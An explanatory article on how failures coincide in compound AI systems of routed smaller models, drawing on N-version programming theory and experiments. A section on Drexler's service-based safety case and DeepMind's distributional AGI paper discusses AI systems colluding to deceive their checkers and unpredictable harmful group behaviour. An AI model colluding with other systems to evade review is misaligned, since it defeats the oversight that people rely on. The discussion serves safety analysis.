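# Safety of AI systems built from many routed smaller models

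## What a routed system of smaller models is and how it can fail

A compound AI system is an AI product in which several models, often along with ordinary computer programs, work together to produce one result. Most of the models are language models, which are programs that learned from large amounts of text and answer a written request with more text. Many compound systems contain a router, which decides which model receives a request or part of one. Often, most of the models it chooses from are smaller and cheaper than the large general models that AI companies sell as their best. The alternative is to send every request to one large model. Which design is safer depends heavily on how the parts fail together, which engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants studied for decades before language models existed.

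*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, traces the recent term "compound AI system" to a post by Berkeley's AI research group. A second survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), applies it to multi-agent systems, language-model pipelines and anything else that tackles a task with several interacting components. Microsoft already sells one such system, *model-router*, a trained model that picks a language model for each prompt based on the prompt's complexity, the cost and the expected performance. Its product page lists 18 models to pick from, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI.

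### One request through an example system

Customers of an imaginary travel insurer write to an AI assistant. One customer uploads a hotel bill, explains that the airline cancelled a flight and this meant a night in Lisbon, and asks what the insurer will pay.

The message goes first to the router, which sends a piece of the work to each of three specialists. A specialist is a smaller model that the developers trained or chose for one kind of task, called its home task. One specialist extracts the date and the amount from the bill. Another finds the clause of the policy that applies. The third calculates the payment from the amount and the clause. A combining step then turns the three results into a letter, and a checker compares the letter with the policy before it goes out.

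Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, describe the usual components of these systems. In their scheme, a router chooses one model before any model has run. This is cheap when the choice is right but reduces accuracy when it is wrong. A cascade runs the cheapest model first and moves to a stronger one only if the answer scores too low. The insurer's checker would be a verifier if it could trigger a new attempt, and a guardrail if it only filtered out forbidden content.

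Now suppose the bill is for €142 and the first specialist returns €412. The third specialist then applies the right clause to the wrong amount. The letter is polite and internally consistent, and the checker approves it because it has the policy but not the bill. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that raises no alarm. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) describes the same failure in medical data analysis, where an invented value "does not fail visibly" but changes the result of its own step and of every step built on it.

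### Faults, failures and independence

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a part, from a failure, which is a wrong output that the defect causes on some input. The standard source for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which some input activates a fault, the resulting error spreads until it becomes a failure, and the failure of one part becomes a fault for the next. If the insurer's first specialist has trouble reading faint print, that fault is always present but causes a failure only when a faint bill arrives, so a test set of crisp scans will miss it.

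A system can also fail when every part does what its makers asked. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, includes failures that occur because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. If the insurer's written instructions omit a limit on hotel costs, all three specialists can follow them exactly and the customer will still get too much. The checker works from the same instructions, so it will approve the letter.

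That last case is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail because of one shared cause. Other shared causes might be an outdated policy document, an outage at the company that hosts the models, or a weakness that all the specialists inherited from the model they were built from. A coincident failure is any case where two or more parts fail on the same input, whatever the reason, and some will happen by chance alone.

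How often models fail together by chance depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that one model's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. If they are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two models that each fail on 1 input in 100 both fail on 1 in 10,000. Real models rarely fail independently, partly because some inputs are harder than others for all of them.

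### Routing, splitting and voting

A system with several models has several chances to get the answer right only if the models are arranged to provide them, though people often describe any such system that way. The differences between arrangements are large. Suppose each part fails on 1% of its inputs, independently of the others.

Routing sends each request to one model. If the router never errs and each specialist fails on 1% of its own task, the system fails on 1% of requests, however many specialists it has. The other specialists can't make up for a failure because they don't receive the request. Routing errors raise the failure rate. If 2% of requests reach the wrong specialist, and that specialist gets half of them wrong, the rate roughly doubles to 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%.

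Splitting divides one request into steps that must all come out right, which engineers call a series arrangement. If each of ten steps independently succeeds with probability 0.99, all ten succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. This calculation is a little pessimistic because it assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. But *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that when a cheap model returns a subtly wrong intermediate result, even a strong model at the next step has to reason from it.

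Voting gives the same job to several models and takes the majority answer. This redundancy means the system can survive the failure of some of its parts. If each model fails independently 1% of the time, a two-out-of-three vote fails when two or all three models fail, so its failure rate is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, about 3 in 10,000. The system is also less likely to fail silently, because two models that are wrong in different ways leave no majority, and the system can report the disagreement. It returns a wrong answer without warning only when at least two models give the same wrong answer.

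All of that gain depends on the models making independent errors. If the three models always fail on the same inputs and in the same way, the vote fails 1% of the time, just like one model, but costs three times as much. Gravara and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they had one small model answer school mathematics questions repeatedly and took the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose from 72% with one attempt to 84% with eight, then fell to 83% with sixteen because frequent wrong answers had begun to win the vote. With independent errors at the same rate, a majority of sixteen would have been right about 95% of the time.

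The insurer's assistant has six models. Five of them (the router, three specialists and the combining step) must all work for a letter to be right. At 99% reliability each, all five succeed 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time. The sixth, the checker, is the only protection against their failures. If it misses one failure in ten, whatever the cause, the share of letters that go out wrong drops from 4.9% to about 0.5%. If it tends to miss the same errors as the specialists, the share stays closer to 4.9%.

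### Why people build them anyway

The main reason to build systems from smaller models is cost. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) count a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They argue for using small models in agents, programs in which a language model calls software tools to carry out a task, because they observe that most of an agent's calls to the model are narrow and repetitive. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest steps.

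Measured savings usually come with some loss of quality. The three systems that Gravara and colleagues built cost 27% to 71% less than a single large model and responded 21% to 60% faster, but were 2.5 to 4 points less accurate. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *Planner-as-Router*, cut costs by 44% and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. However, their tasks were hard enough that even the all-large system solved only 29.0% of them, and with 54 tasks the difference in accuracy is within statistical error. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) tested three small models on seven business tasks and found that they often did poorly inside a harness (the program around the model) designed for a large one. After the harness was adapted, a small model could match a large one at 8% of the cost.

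Paul and Nandy report the most impressive figure, 72% lower cost at 97.3% of the large model's quality, over 2,400 multi-step workflows. When quality fell below a threshold, their system reran the failed steps on the large model. In the experiment, it detected these drops by checking the correct answers, whereas a deployed system would have to rely on another model's judgment. The reruns occurred in fewer than 4% of workflows, but the total loss of quality was under 3%, so they may account for a fair part of the result.

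If the savings reduce accuracy, the argument that smaller models are safer has to rest on something else, usually testing. Each part has a narrow job, so developers can define in advance what counts as right. Tzanis and Klontzas narrowed the job so far that their models never write text and only choose among listed options, such as which of 157 biomedical tools to run and which value from the user's request to put in which field. The researchers found no invented content in 10,888 calls, compared with 5.5% to 19.7% of the calls from language-model agents on the same requests, and anyone can replay the run decision by decision. The models can still choose the wrong option from the list, and a format check will seldom catch that error.

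A study of a working home-automation system gives some evidence of how well tests of separate parts predict the performance of the whole. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) divided the system's language-model calls into five kinds: recognizing what the user wants, classifying the action, matching words to devices, planning, and writing code. They tested nine models on each kind. When a request named a device that the building did not have, the models still issued 70 commands, 53 of which named a real device other than the one requested. The researchers then ran the whole system in one home. Using a large hosted model only for planning and code gave 39 successes in 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, at 28% of the cost. Moving device control to a local model led to one fewer success in 26 cases, close to the four-point loss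 that the separate tests had predicted. However, one case is weak evidence, and a single judge who knew which setup was running scored every case.

The full run also exposed problems that no test of a single call could have found. One function in the surrounding software returned an empty record every time, so correctly written code that used it always read zero. A program that could not reach a language model fell back to a statistical summary without warning. Several requests never reached the code-writing step because the software matched them to ready-made recipes. The first two failures were silent, and both occurred in the connections between parts. Belcak and colleagues expect modular systems to be "faster to debug". That is plausible when a developer already knows which module is at fault, but Gravara and colleagues list identifying the module that caused a loss of quality as an unsolved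 problem.

### The safety case for narrow services, and the worry about collections

The best-known safety argument for collections of narrow systems predates these products. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very high capability could come from many AI services, each doing a bounded task and calling on others. He offered this as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI as a single self-improving agent with its own goals. He called it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), an abbreviation that some authors now also use for compound AI systems.

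Part of Drexler's argument is ordinary engineering. When parts have defined functions and interfaces, developers can test each part and then the whole, reuse parts that have proved stable, limit what information each one receives, duplicate parts, and monitor what goes on inside the system. The other part is that systems can check one another. Developers can set some to propose answers and others to criticize them, so that a deception succeeds only if they all collude. Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as their histories, knowledge and roles diverge. In a suitable design, adding more untrustworthy parts can make the whole more trustworthy.

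That second part depends mostly on diversity. Drexler writes that independent review and adversarial testing require reviewers and testers who really are independent. He also warns that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behavior, and says that his model eases the problem of controlling advanced AI but does not solve it.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people do, might first appear as a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example of a financial report, agent A assigns the work, agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs the analysis in code, and agent A writes it up. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. Harmful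 group behavior may likewise be impossible to predict from what is known about each agent, and responsibility for it is hard to trace when so many agents are involved.

That paper is about large future networks, but its point also applies to an insurer's assistant, which is smaller and won't soon become a general intelligence. The assistant can settle claims, but none of its specialist models can do so alone. Even if every specialist passes all its tests, the assistant's ability to settle claims hasn't been tested.

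The two positions overlap. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner, and they think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because overseers can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than the inside of one opaque model. They differ from him on similarity between agents. They see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies coordinate well, whereas Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. Yet by their own account, the layers of safeguards they propose are robust only if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated".

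The hopeful argument and the worried one both depend on two things that neither establishes: whether failures coincide less among several smaller models than among repeated uses of one large model, and whether people or their monitoring programs notice more of the failures that remain.

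## What probability theory says about parts that fail together

Only measurement can show how often particular models fail together, but probability theory shows what to measure and undermines some common assumptions even without data. Most of the theory dates from the 1980s, when engineers were trying to guard against programming errors by having separate teams write the same program and running all the versions side by side. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, recall that early practitioners gave little thought to why the versions should fail independently. These practitioners seem to have assumed that keeping the teams apart would make the failures independent.

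### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption is wrong even if the teams have no contact. They considered all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose program would fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Developing two versions independently then means picking two of these programmers at random.

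On any one input the two picks are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². But a system receives many different inputs, and its failure rate is an average over all of them, with common inputs counting for more. Let p be the average of θ(x), which is the probability that a single version fails. Two versions fail together with a probability equal to the average of θ(x)². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

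P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p² alone. The variance is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure, and each version fails with probability 0.1 on the other 10%. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 10% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times as often. This is because when the first version fails, the input must be one of the 10% that can cause failures, and the second version fails on those inputs 10% of the time instead of 1%.

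Two programs can fail together more often than independence predicts if people find the same inputs hard, even if the programs contain different faults and their programmers made different mistakes. A low failure rate does not prevent this. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of the traffic consists of an input that every program handles correctly, and each program fails only 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% that independence predicts.

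The argument also applies to language models, and it applies almost exactly when one model answers the same question repeatedly, choosing its words partly at random. The answers are then independent given the question, as the theory assumes, and θ(x) is how often the model gets question x wrong. Anyone can estimate θ(x) by asking the question many times, whereas estimating it for human programmers would require many teams to write the same program.

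Specialists trained from one base model fit the theory less well. They resemble draws from a narrower population whose members have all inherited the same weaknesses. Difficulty then tends to vary more from input to input, because some inputs cause nearly all of these specialists to fail and others cause almost none to fail. Specialists from different base models should therefore fail together less often on average, provided they are equally accurate.

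### How much a vote can gain

Majority votes among versions with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in reliability. In each row below, a version fails on 1% of all inputs, and the rows differ only in how concentrated those failures are. The last column gives the rate at which at least two of three versions are wrong.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Two versions both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
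|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The first row assumes that versions fail independently. In the second, voting cuts the failure rate to less than a third of a single version's, compared with about a thirty-fourth under independence. In the third row voting gives no improvement, and in the fourth it does worse than a single version. A majority vote helps on inputs that most versions get right and hurts on inputs that most get wrong.

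Eckhardt and Lee proved that if no input causes more than half the population of versions to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version. If some inputs do cause more than half to fail, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of such inputs as versions are added, and that share can be higher than the failure rate with only a few versions. In one of their examples, seven versions gave the lowest failure rate. In another, no input caused more than a tenth of the population to fail, and each version failed 2 times in 10,000. Using five versions cut that rate about a hundredfold, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions because they had no data to estimate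 real ones, so the figures show what can happen, not what is typical. Gravara and colleagues measured a real case in which extra votes did harm, with accuracy falling slightly between eight and sixteen attempts.

Eckhardt and Lee counted any wrong majority as a failure, even when the wrong versions disagreed and the voter could have raised an alarm. They had flight control in mind and assumed that nobody could take over safely. An insurer can pass a disputed claim to a clerk, so the last column is too pessimistic for an insurer by the share of cases in which most versions are wrong but their wrong answers differ.

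Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a similar limit for language models that answer true-or-false questions. They assumed that each error depends on a hidden score with one component shared by all the models and another specific to each model. Suppose every model is right 80% of the time. If the shared component accounts for half the variance of the score, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, will be wrong 11.7% of the time. If it accounts for a tenth, the minimum error rate is about 0.4%. They also proved that if errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models, so choosing a weaker model over a stronger one can help only when errors are correlated.

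### Versions built by different methods

So far, both versions have come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams build by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, because what is hard with one method may be easy with the other. The probability that both versions fail becomes

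P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If a and b are the probabilities that versions from methods A and B fail on a given input, the product ab is at most the average of a² and b². Averaged over all inputs, an AB pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If AA and BB pairs fail together equally often, mixing the methods can't hurt a system that needs only one version to be right.

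If two methods are not equally good, a pair with one version from each can fail together more often than a pair from the better method. Take A to be the method from the first example, whose versions fail on 1% of inputs and whose pairs fail together on 0.1%. Let B fail on 20% of inputs regardless of difficulty. The versions in an AB pair fail independently, yet both fail on 1% × 20% = 0.2% of inputs, twice as often as an AA pair. A company that replaces a second copy of a good model with a poor model from another maker, for the sake of diversity, may likewise make joint failures more common.

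A two-out-of-three vote among versions built with different methods can fail more often than a vote among copies of one version. Suppose 3% of inputs are hard and fall into three equal groups. A version built with method A always fails on groups 1 and 2, one built with method B on groups 2 and 3, and one built with method C on groups 3 and 1. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but on every hard input two of the three are wrong, so the vote fails on 3%. Three copies of the A version would fail on only 2%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods for such a vote, at least none whose conditions anyone could check in practice.

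It is unclear how often real methods achieve a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative result came from an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could at the time justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Testing may also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike in what they still get wrong.

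All these results concern averages over the versions a method might produce, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. For example, two programs that happen to fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, even if both came from the same population. Knowing how a company built its models therefore doesn't replace testing the ones it uses.

### Two specialists and a router

Negative covariance between failures is most likely among specialist models, because their developers aim for different strengths. Suppose the insurer sells travel and pet insurance, has a specialist for each, and receives equal numbers of both kinds of claim. Each specialist fails on 1% of the claims in its own specialty and 30% of the others.

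Each specialist fails on 15.5% of all claims. If their failures were independent across all claims, both would fail on 0.155² = 2.4% of them. But every claim falls in one specialist's area, where that specialist fails 1% of the time and the other fails 30% of the time. If their failures are independent within each kind of claim, both fail on only 1% × 30% = 0.3% of claims, an eighth of the 2.4%, and the covariance is about −0.021.

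A nuclear reactor's protection system can benefit fully from such a pair, because either version can shut the reactor down and an emergency goes unanswered only if both fail. An assistant has to return one answer, so its customers don't get the 0.3% failure rate. If the router sends every claim to its home specialist, the failure rate is 1%. If it sends 5% of claims to the wrong specialist, the rate is 95% × 1% + 5% × 30% = 2.45%. Each percentage point of misrouting adds 0.29 points. A single large model that failed on 2% of both kinds would fail less often than this system if the router misdirected more than about 3.4% of claims.

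To reach 0.3%, the system would need a best-possible router, an imaginary router that picks a model that gets the claim right whenever there is one. Such a router would have to identify the travel claims that the travel specialist would get wrong and send exactly those to the pet specialist, which is much harder than recognizing that a claim is about a dog.

Even the 0.3% may be optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues show that when inputs fall into classes, the departure from independence is the sum of the covariance between classes and the average covariance within them. The covariance between classes is strongly negative because the specialists have different home tasks. The covariance within classes is probably positive, because a travel claim that the travel specialist gets wrong is likely to be unusually hard, and the pet specialist is likely to get it wrong too. In the worst case, the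 pet specialist fails on every travel claim that the travel specialist gets wrong, and vice versa for pet claims. Both then fail on 1% of claims, which is still well under 2.4%, but the best possible router would do no better than one that sorted claims perfectly by kind.

The differences between models that make routing worthwhile also make voting less reliable. If we add a third specialist, for home insurance, that also fails on 1% of claims in its own field and 30% of others, every claim has one model that handles it well and two that handle it poorly. If all three vote, and their errors are independent on claims of a given kind, at least two are wrong on 9.4% of claims, compared with a 1% failure rate under perfect routing. By contrast, if three general models each failed independently on 2% of every kind of claim, routing among them would achieve nothing, but a vote would reduce the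 failure rate to about 0.12%. Routing works best when the models are good at different kinds of question, while voting needs several models that are good at the same question and make different mistakes on it.

For the same reason, disagreement between the two original specialists is a poor sign that the home specialist is wrong. In 1,000 claims, the home specialist is right and the other wrong on about 297, while the home specialist is wrong and the other right on only about 7. A clerk who looked into every disagreement would find the home specialist right about 98% of the time. The comparison does catch 7 of the home specialist's 10 failures, but it flags nearly a third of all claims. A second travel specialist that failed on 1% of travel claims, independently of the first, would catch nearly all the failures while flagging about 2% of claims.

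### Correlation helps parts in series

When all parts must work, coincident failures are an advantage. Two steps that each fail with probability p spoil a request with probability

P(at least one fails) = 2p − P(both fail).

If the steps fail together more often, their failures are spread over fewer requests. In the example with 10% hard inputs, two steps in series fail on 1.9% of requests, compared with 1.99% if their failures were independent. In a redundant arrangement, the same correlation raises the failure rate tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Both rates change by 0.09 percentage points, which is small relative to the series failure rate.

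Longer chains gain more when failures overlap. Ten independent steps at 99% each all succeed on 90.4% of requests. If the same tenth of requests is hard for every step, and each step fails on those with probability 0.1, the chain succeeds on 93.5%. It would succeed on 99% if the ten steps always failed on the same requests, and on 90% if no two steps ever did. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore understates a chain's reliability when the steps share hard inputs, and overstates it when each step tends to fail on requests that are easy for the others, because negative covariance between failures makes a chain less reliable.

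The insurer's original assistant contains both arrangements, with five parts in series and a checker behind them. With independent failures, 4.9% of letters contained an error and about 0.5% were sent with one. If the five parts instead always fail on the same letters, only 1% of letters contain an error, and an independent checker that still misses one error in ten lets through 0.1% of all letters. If the checker also misses exactly those letters, it catches nothing and the full 1% are sent. The best design would use parts that fail together in the chain and a checker that fails on different letters. Building all six from one base model probably makes the chain a little more reliable than it would be with independent failures, and the checker much less useful.

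### A ceiling on routers and votes

Routing and voting cannot raise a system's accuracy above 1 − w, where w is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A router, a cascade or a vote returns an answer that at least one model in the pool gave, so on those questions the system is wrong whatever rule it uses. This limit holds however the failures are distributed among the models.

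The best possible router reaches this ceiling because it fails only on the share w of questions that every model gets wrong. If the most accurate single model fails on a share e of the questions, no router or vote can improve on it by more than e − w. The ceiling for the two specialists in the basic example is 99.7%. A high ceiling does not guarantee that a particular rule will reach it. The three methods in the voting example have a ceiling of 100%, since at least one of them is right on every input, but their vote is right on only 97%.

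*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a web page on a comparison of 67 language models, presents the same argument and also applies it to debate. The argument holds for debate only if the models keep their answers. If they revise them after reading one another's, the system may give an answer that none of them gave at first. The theorem also doesn't cover a combining step that writes something new. Such a step can correctly answer a question that every model got wrong, but it can also introduce an error where a model was right. Whether real pools come near the ceiling depends on the measured rate at which all the models are wrong, which is sensitive to grading. An audit reduced the page's count for one mathematics test from 17 questions in 330 to none.

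### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Researchers often summarize shared errors by the pairwise correlation, which is zero when two models' errors are independent and one when they always coincide. With three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once.

Suppose models A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong half the time, and A and B fail independently. The table lists three possible rules for when C is wrong. Under each rule, C's errors are independent of A's and of B's, taken separately, so all the pairwise correlations are zero.

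| When C is wrong | All-wrong rate | Best-possible router is right | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Half the time, independently of both | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, the number of wrong models is always zero or two, so all three are never wrong at once. In the last row, it is always one or three, so whenever A and B are both wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, C is wrong too. Comparing the models only in pairs would not distinguish these pools. A low all-wrong rate also does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. The pool in the first row has the highest ceiling but the worst vote, because whenever one of its models is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too, and together they outvote the third.

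Coin-flip models overstate the problem for a small pool of reliable models. The pairwise figures set an upper limit on how often all three models are wrong together, because that can't happen more often than any two of them are wrong together. If three models each fail 1% of the time and are pairwise independent, all three are wrong between 0 and 0.01% of the time and a majority is wrong between 0.01% and 0.03% of the time, which is precise enough for many purposes.

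Assuming that models fail independently can cause an enormous error in a large pool. Suppose every model fails on the same 0.5% of questions, and on the rest each model fails independently 10% of the time. Any two models are both wrong on about 1.5% of questions, against 1.1% under independence, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.04, which most people would treat as negligible. Yet ten models are all wrong on 0.5% of questions, when they would all be wrong on about one question in six billion if their failures were independent. To find the 0.5%, someone has to count the questions that all ten models miss.

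## Experiments with independently written programs, by people and by AI

The surest way to find out how often separately built parts fail together is to build many of them and count the shared failures. Software engineers have done this since the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a vote among their versions decides the output. Chen and Avizienis proposed it as the software counterpart of duplicated hardware. Avizienis acknowledged that the method depends on the conjecture that teams working apart will rarely make errors that affect two versions at the same point. He also suggested that voting could replace some of the usual testing.

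### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the conjecture statistically. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

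Each student received 15 worked examples. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. These tests were different for each program so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that these inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

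Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the average program failed about 700 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced an expected 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Using programmers from two universities didn't help either, since every shared fault in the first analysis involved programs from both.

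Voting still improved reliability substantially. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that a majority vote among three of the programs failed, on average, about 37 times in a million, one-nineteenth the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed about once in a million, more than 600 times less often than one program.

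### Why the programs failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when the program rounds the numbers first. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers allowed for only one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Programs that contain the same mistake may therefore fail together often or rarely.

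Programs with different mistakes can also fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and found that many of those that caused coincident failures were in unrelated parts of the programs. Bishop (1995) describes one way this can happen, which he calls error masking, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*.

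Suppose the travel insurer rejects a claim if any of several exclusions applies. One program sometimes wrongly applies the extreme sports exclusion, and another makes unrelated errors about the alcohol exclusion. Neither error matters if some other exclusion applies, because the insurer should reject the claim anyway. Both errors therefore show only on valid claims, which correspond to the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. If a tenth of claims are valid and the programs make their internal errors independently, their visible failures coincide ten times as often as they would if those failures were independent, even though the programs share only the claims they receive.

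The anti-missile program contains many of these either-or conditions. Bishop estimated that masking could make coincident failures in the program ten to a hundred times as common, and he called the program something of a worst case. So the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson observed may come as much from the structure of the problem as from programmers' shared habits of thought.

Another possible cause of shared faults is the specification, which all the versions have in common. Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the shared faults in their experiment, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. But it was the main source of shared faults in most other early experiments. In one that Bishop describes, on reactor shutdown software, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing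 removed most of the coding errors but few of the faults from the specification, perhaps because the testers worked from the same document.

Programmers can misread an unclear specification in different ways. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program, and all seven remaining faults came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of them each appeared in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently. In earlier versions of these programs, Bishop found pairs of faults that could never make both programs fail on the same input, because one program erred only by returning 1 instead of 0 and the other only by returning 0 instead of 1. Similarly, two claims assistants would never err on the same claim if one erred only by approving bad claims and the other only by rejecting good ones.

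### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted their criticisms at length and answered them in a 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, although they conceded that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only a check before programs entered the experiment. A study by Shimeall and Leveson had also found that even extensive testing was unlikely to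 reveal the faults that caused coincident failures.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote flight control software in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested those programs for independence, and that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. They added that the 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and many intermediate values, which left the teams little room to differ. The researchers in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, including Kelly, did test for independence and rejected it.

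Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if most versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and the system returns no wrong result. Knight and Leveson, like Eckhardt and Lee, counted this as a failure because the system returns no result when it should return one. Their definition is reasonable for an anti-missile system, where there is no time for a person to settle a disagreement between versions.

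Knight and Leveson were right about independence, the one thing they had tested. They claimed only that it did not hold for this problem, and that nobody should count on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as one failure in a billion flight hours. Their critics were partly right about process. In a later flight control experiment, a coordinator sent every correction of the specification to all the teams, and Bishop reports that no specification faults survived acceptance testing. The programs contained far fewer faults per line than those written by Knight and Leveson's students. But the average group of three versions was only about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times if the voter could also correct errors in the versions as they ran. Without that correction, the gain was smaller than the nineteenfold gain in Knight and Leveson's data, so the better process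 had not made voting itself more effective.

### Whether voting pays without independence

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that even a nineteenfold gain may justify three versions if spending the same money on a single version would improve it by less. According to Littlewood and his co-authors, he held that three programs of ordinary quality, combined by a vote, would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program given all the effort. He also expected the advantage to grow as programs improved.

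Littlewood and colleagues tested this last expectation by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's pool, one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting dropped from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed four programs, then rose to 59-fold after they had removed ten. Data from the NASA experiment showed roughly the opposite trend. Voting only halved the failure rate in the test condition where single programs were most reliable, but cut it 64-fold where they failed 0.6% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell in advance which trend a given project would follow.

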